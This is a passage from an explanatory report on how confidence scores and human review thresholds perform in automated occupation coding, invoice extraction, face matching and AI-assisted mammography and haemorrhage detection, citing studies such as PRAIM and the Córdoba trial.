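Catching 80% of the errors requires reviewing two-thirds of the jobs, and a third of the accepted codes are still wrong. The threshold catches 10 to 14 percentage points more of the errors than random review. For NIOCCS, an operator can calculate selective risk (about 59% and 42%) but not the share of all errors caught, because the operator can't see the codes the program withholds.

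NIOCCS also has a lower selective risk when the categories are broader. It put about 80% of the jobs it coded in the right one of 23 major groups, so its selective risk is about 20% for a researcher who needs only the major group.

The human codes aren't a perfect standard either. Buckner-Petty and colleagues wanted to link each job to a database of physical demands, and their coders took account of which codes had data there. Some of the programs' "errors" may have been reasonable codes that had no data in the database. On the other hand, the test left out jobs with too little information for a person to code, which would presumably have been hard for the programs too.

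Missing information can also reduce coverage. Without industry codes, NIOCCS gave detailed codes for only 31% and 45% of the jobs, but those codes agreed somewhat better with the human ones. Helppie-McFall and Sonnega (2018), in *Feasibility and Reliability of Automated Coding of Occupation*, found that NIOCCS coded 60–72% of jobs in data from a long-running study of older Americans, while a professional coder coded 95–100%. They concluded that NIOCCS could reduce the number of jobs people had to code but wasn't ready to replace human coders.

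France's statistical office, INSEE, created a much larger set of correct answers when it adopted a new classification of occupations. *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* (Malherbe, Coudin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two coders labelled each of about 100,000 census answers, with a third person to arbitrate. The new automatic system was at least as accurate as the old one for people's current jobs, but less accurate for the previous jobs of retired and unemployed people, more of whom had answered on paper. A single accuracy figure for the whole census would have hidden this difference. Sending some answers to human coders raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

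### Invoices at Basware

Basware's software reads invoices so that its customers don't have to type them in. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) describes an attempt to improve the software's confidence scores. Six models each predict where a piece of information is on the page, and the software reads the text there. An invoice can be processed without a person only if confidence is high enough for the invoice number, date, subtotal, tax and total.

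If each of the five fields were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all five would be right on only 77% of invoices. In practice, errors cluster on badly laid-out invoices, so a score for the whole document has to account for all the fields together.

The old system measured confidence mainly by how many of the six models agreed, which allowed only six levels. It also had a finer score based on how strongly the models marked each spot, but it gave very low confidence to most invoices, including more than 5,000 correct ones in a test set of 24,000.

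The researchers left the six models alone and built a separate predictor of their mistakes:

1. For each field, a small neural network compares the six models' marks and summarises them in 24 numbers.
2. The system adds 27 simpler statistics, such as how widely the marks are spread, which makes 255 numbers for the five fields.
3. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether all five fields are right.
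4. A calibration curve adjusts the prediction to match observed accuracy.

The networks, the trees, the calibration curve and the final test each used separate invoices from a set of about 240,000 real ones with known answers. Failure AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.911. The gain came from using more information about how the models disagreed. The calibration curve didn't contribute because it doesn't change how the invoices are ranked.

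The new score would have raised coverage from 65.6% to 73.2% at the accuracy Basware required in production. Reviewers would have checked 26.8% of invoices instead of 34.4%, about a fifth fewer. After the final step, the scores were almost perfectly calibrated.

The saving in actual use may differ, because the comparison was with the old fine-grained score, whereas Basware had been relying mainly on the number of models that agreed. The test also included only single-page invoices with a layout the system recognised, so it left out the unfamiliar documents on which a confidence score matters most.

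Kivimäki and colleagues don't disclose the accuracy that Basware requires, so readers can't calculate the selective risk. Without the selective risk and the overall error rate, they can't calculate the error capture rate either. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 0.760 to 0.842, but it averages accuracy over all levels of coverage and doesn't give the accuracy at 73.2% coverage.

Some of the measured errors were mistakes in the ground truth, which people had typed in. The researchers suggest finding these by rechecking invoices where the software had high confidence but appeared to be wrong. This would help, but it would miss cases where the typist and the software made the same mistake.

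### Matching faces

Tests of face-matching software, such as NIST's, report error rates at a given similarity threshold. For database searches, one useful figure is how often the software returns a match for someone who isn't in the database. This rate can differ between groups, and a difference of the same size can have very different effects on the matches that police receive.

Suppose a police force runs 2,000 searches for people in each of two groups. At the same threshold, searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match 1% of the time in group A and 5% of the time in group B. If the person is in the database, the right photograph always ranks first, and it passes the threshold 90% of the time. The table shows the share of returned matches that are wrong.

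| Share of people who are in the database | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 50 of 950 (5.3%) |
| One in twenty | 19 of 109 (17%) | 95 of 185 (51%) |

In this example the top-ranked photograph is wrong only when the person isn't in the database. The threshold therefore catches 99% of the errors in group A and 95% in group B in every row, but selective risk in group B ranges from about 5% to more than 50%. A laboratory test can measure the false match rates for each group, but the share of people who are in the database depends on whom the police search for. The force would have to check a random sample of its own matches from each group against independent evidence of the people's identities to learn the selective risk.

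## Studies in medical imaging

Breast screening is one of the strongest tests of confidence scores because a missed cancer usually comes to light, whereas a police force may never learn that a face match was wrong. Screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of women, and radiologists find cancer in about six of every thousand. If a mammogram looks suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, and a biopsy determines whether she has cancer. If a woman is cleared but has cancer, it often shows up before her next appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer, which Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) defines as one diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a negative screen.

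Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are an imperfect check on the cases a system accepts as normal. They take years to appear, and some grew after the screen, so neither a radiologist nor software could have detected them. A slow-growing tumour may also go unnoticed until a later round, so the Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* counted some women as free of cancer only after two further negative screens.

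Leaving out interval cancers can make a score look much better than it is. Researchers in Victoria, Australia, scored 149,105 screening examinations with their own software. The highest-scoring tenth contained 93% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 42% of the interval cancers. A threshold set to send this tenth to a radiologist would have included 82% of all known cancers.

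### Labelling only the confident cases

The largest study of such software in routine use is PRAIM, which ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women, of whom 260,739 had AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every examination, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

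The software, made by the German company Vara, scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). It uses one set of models to pick out normal cases and another to pick out suspicious ones. The developers used earlier German screening data to set the thresholds so that the software would label about 60% of examinations normal and mark about 1.5% as highly suspicious. It makes no prediction for the remaining cases, about 40%.

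Radiologists see the "normal" label in their list of cases before they read the images. The warning about a suspicious case, which Vara calls the safety net, appears only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. It shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net therefore flags possible errors by the radiologist, whereas most of the systems described so far flag their own possible errors.

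In the AI group, the safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 9% of the warnings were therefore for women with cancer, compared with 0.6% of all women in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and the study doesn't show how many of those women had cancer.

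### What voluntary use does to the comparison

PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used it. Some radiologists preferred the AI viewer for cases labelled normal and their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the control group with more of the women likely to have cancer.

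To correct for this, the researchers estimated each examination's chance of being read with AI, given which radiologists read it and what the software predicted. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
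| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was 8% higher with AI before adjustment and 17.6% higher after it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding on recalls is much less robust, because recalls were 16% higher with AI before adjustment but 2.5% lower after it. Perhaps some of the radiologists who used the AI viewer most also recalled unusually many women.

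Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with a simulated placebo, which should have shown no effect on detection. The estimated effect was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. That interval is wide enough to rule out only a large bias, though they conclude that none remained. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that supplied the AI models. Vara updated the models three times during the study, so the results cover several versions of the system.

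The study is good evidence that the system works in ordinary clinics and reasonable evidence that it helps radiologists find more cancers. But the higher detection rate doesn't show that the "normal" label is safe, because the safety net could raise the number of cancers found even if the label caused radiologists to miss some.

### The cancers among cases labelled normal

PRAIM can test the label directly, because the software scored every woman and radiologists read every examination.

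| Examinations labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations labelled normal using the threshold, or about one per 5,800 examinations. These were 1.6% of all the cancers they detected.

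The control group gives a better estimate of the label's error rate because its radiologists read the images without AI support. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's normal-labelled cases, but they found only 20. They may have looked less carefully at images labelled normal, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on images with no label. But they sent about the same share to consensus as the control group did and recalled slightly more, which doesn't suggest that they simply deferred to the label. The radiologists' choice of viewer could also have affected the numbers, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

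The 45 cancers don't include interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine after two to three years of follow-up. There could be many. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of participants' cancers in 2011–2016. If that rate still held, about 1,200 cancers would have appeared later among the women in PRAIM, besides the 2,881 that radiologists detected. If the software had labelled even a quarter of those women normal, the normal group would contain about 345 cancers, or one in 760 women.

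The researchers also calculated that leaving the examinations labelled normal unread would have reduced reading by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women with a normal label to find those 45 cancers, or 68 recalls for each cancer, compared with about six among the other women.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they do now. But the rate of detected cancers among those cases would be about 14 per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the full workload, and the higher rate might make radiologists more suspicious or more alert.

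### Partly autonomous reading in Córdoba

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this kind of automation in a prospective trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, published in *Nature Medicine*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results. Each examination went through two separate processes. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, software called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

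The software labelled 19,917 examinations normal, which cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The standard process checked all of these examinations too, so the trial amounts to a full audit of the accepted cases. The audit couldn't reveal cancers that both processes missed.

| | Standard reading | Partly autonomous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Found by this process alone | 24 | 54 |
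| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The partly autonomous process missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. The software had labelled 11 of them normal, and radiologists using AI support had missed the other 13. The 11 cancers were 4.4% of all the cancers found and gave a selective risk of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800 accepted examinations. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly be half or nearly double that.

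The partly autonomous process nevertheless found 30 more cancers overall, because AI-supported radiologists found 54 that standard reading missed. An operator who looked only at the totals would not know that automation had led to 11 missed cancers. The trial does not show that these misses were necessary for the overall gain, since radiologists could read the high-scoring cases with AI support and still check the others.

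The higher recall rate did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse than standard reading. Based on the percentages, there were about 220 more recalls, about 190 of them for women without cancer. Under the partly autonomous process, all the recalls came from the 11,384 examinations that people read, so radiologists recalled about 15% of those women. The programme's rules may have contributed. According to an earlier study there, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, a woman was recalled if either radiologist asked for it, with no consensus conference to overrule them.

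Nine of the 11 cancers labelled normal were in tomosynthesis examinations, which image the breast in thin slices, although fewer than half of all examinations were of this type. The reported workload reductions imply about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations labelled normal, and one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms labelled normal. The threshold may be too lenient for tomosynthesis. But tomosynthesis can often show radiologists cancers that ordinary mammograms hide, so they may have found a larger share of the software's misses in those examinations.

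*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an early study of the trade-off between missed cancers and workload, tested different cut-offs for a 1-to-10 score on 2,652 examinations. Treating scores up to 5 as normal reduced the reading workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers from reading, while treating only scores of 1 and 2 as normal reduced it by 17% and excluded 1%. About a quarter of the women in the sample had cancer, so the reduction in workload would differ in a real screening programme.

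The right threshold may also differ between clinics. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The images from those 12 sites differed enough from the earlier ones that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

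### What follow-up has shown so far

According to OncoDaily, the Córdoba trial's paired design prevented it from assessing interval cancers. If either process finds a woman's cancer, doctors treat her, so that cancer can never become an interval cancer that the other process missed. But following the 19,917 women whom the software labelled normal would still show how many more of them had cancer.

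The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening, so it could compare interval cancers between the two groups. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*.

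If the groups were about the same size, those rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that AI support didn't increase interval cancers than that it reduced them. The trial also doesn't show that low-risk mammograms can go unread, because a radiologist still read every one.

### A second opinion on a haemorrhage detector

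Hospitals that buy AI software often get only its answer, with no usable confidence score. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five other models, with different designs, to give a yes-or-no answer for the same task. The confidence score is the number of these models that agree with the commercial program, from zero to five.

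The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans with known answers. The commercial program was wrong on 592 of them, or 20%. Comparing the published counts with the accuracy figures shows that 532 of these errors were missed haemorrhages and 60 were false positives.

The table shows the result of flagging every test scan on which at least one of the five models disagrees with the program. About 45% of the test scans showed a haemorrhage. The table also gives an estimate of the result if only 5% did, which is close to the rate among outpatients at the researchers' hospital. The estimate assumes that scans with and without haemorrhages are otherwise like those in the test.

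| | Test scans | If 5% had haemorrhages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,302 (45%) | 46% |
| Flag precision | 454 of 1,302 (35%) | 8.5% |
| Error capture rate | 454 of 592 (77%) | 70% |
| Selective risk | 138 of 1,617 (8.5%) | 3.1% |

The monitor was clearly better than random review, which would have caught 45% of the errors in the test. But all five models agreed with a wrong answer on 138 scans, including 117 with missed haemorrhages. Most of the 138 scans showed very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding. Adding more models of the same kind might not help, since they can all fail on the same scans.

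Flagging nearly half of all scans would give radiologists a lot of extra checking, so Fang and colleagues proposed a stricter rule. The monitor reports low confidence in a positive call if no more than two of the five models agree with it, and in a negative call only if none do. Their results imply that this rule catches about a third of the program's false positives and only about a fifth of its missed haemorrhages.

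The share of these stricter flags that mark real errors depends heavily on how common haemorrhages are. These approximate figures are derived from the published accuracy gains and false-alarm rates.

| Share of scans with haemorrhages | Flagged positive calls that are wrong | Flagged negative calls that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 15% | 70% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% |

When a condition is rare, positive calls become less reliable and negative calls more reliable, as with the fraud detector at a bank with little fraud. A hospital might therefore want different rules for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic, even if both use the same software.

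Training the five models took 18,370 labelled scans, though the benefit of more data levelled off after about 10,000. Fang and colleagues chose their cut-offs after looking at the program's accuracy at each level of agreement. If they used the test scans for this, the results will be somewhat too good. No radiologists used the monitor in the study, so the gains in accuracy rest on the assumption that a doctor would correct every flagged error.

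### When advice helps radiologists

Whether radiologists correct a flagged error may depend on the information they are given. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

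Few of these conditions have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average judgment of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their answers on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

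The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. Too few cases had a high predicted probability for a firm conclusion about confident positive predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, but also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

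The second mistake can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the probability at 40%. If they are reacting to the same shadow, the AI adds no new information and the radiologist should stay at 40%. Treating the AI's estimate as fully independent evidence would raise the probability to 80%. Even a quarter of that weight would raise it to just above 50%, and the radiologist might order treatment or tests that the evidence doesn't justify.

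This is a serious problem for systems that send only uncertain cases to people, because the AI's advice did harm in those cases. The researchers calculated the best way to divide the work for one abnormality, airspace opacity. If missing it was serious enough, people should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the rest alone, because when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better than radiologists who had its help.

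That policy comes from the experiment's data, and nobody has tested it in a clinic. "Better" here means closer to the specialists' opinion, which might be wrong. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 biopsy-confirmed cancers in examinations that the software had confidently labelled normal, so a human check on confident negatives has some value there.

PRAIM's software already follows part of this advice. It gives no prediction when its confidence is low, and its warnings appear only after the radiologist has formed an opinion. But it still relies on the same radiologist to reconsider. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement in the British GEMINI study, where the original readers never saw the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case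 with the suspicious areas marked. These readers had no earlier decision of their own to defend, but they knew that the AI's result differed from the original decision.

### Simulating deference

The Australian study of 149,105 examinations also simulated different ways to combine software and radiologists. In Victoria, two radiologists read each examination and, if they disagree, a third decides. The researchers counted interval cancers as misses and set the thresholds on separate data. The results are for simulations in which the software does not influence what radiologists decide.

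| Arrangement | Cancers caught | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| Software alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | No human readings |
| Software replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Software decides confident cases, people read the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| Software sends lower-scoring cases to a single reader | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

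The fourth arrangement has two thresholds, one for recalling women and one for clearing them, as in the earlier fraud example. It caught more cancers than the current system and used a fifth as many human readings.

Next, the researchers assumed that radiologists could see the software's answer and would sometimes change their minds when it differed from their own. They varied how often this happened and simulated three kinds of influence: radiologists gave way only when the software was right, only when it was wrong, or equally often in both cases. The third is what people usually mean by automation bias.

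Automation bias can help a single radiologist, because the software caught 75.0% of cancers and the average individual reader caught 66.3%. But it harms a team that outperforms the software. If everyone always deferred to the software, any arrangement in which people made all the final decisions would perform exactly like the software alone, and would catch fewer cancers than the current system. The value of a second opinion comes from cases in which the two opinions differ, so always deferring removes that value.

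The effect of readers deferring to the software depends on who sees its answer. When the software replaced one of the first two readers, only the third reader could see its answer. That reader could defer in about 30% of disagreements, even if the software was wrong every time, before the system caught fewer cancers than it does now. Deference had a much larger effect when a single reader handled lower-scoring cases, because every reader saw the software's answer. If readers deferred only when the software was right, deferring in 15% of disagreements was enough to match the current system. If they deferred only when it was wrong, the share of cancers caught could fall to about 73%.

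The simulations don't show which kind of deference happens in practice. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 48% of the safety net's warnings, and 19% of the women whose warnings they accepted had cancer. If cancer was much rarer among the women behind the 1,156 rejected warnings, the radiologists were good at telling useful warnings from false ones. If it was about as common, they were following the software more or less at random and missed over 200 cancers. Only follow-up of the women whose warnings were rejected can show which happened.
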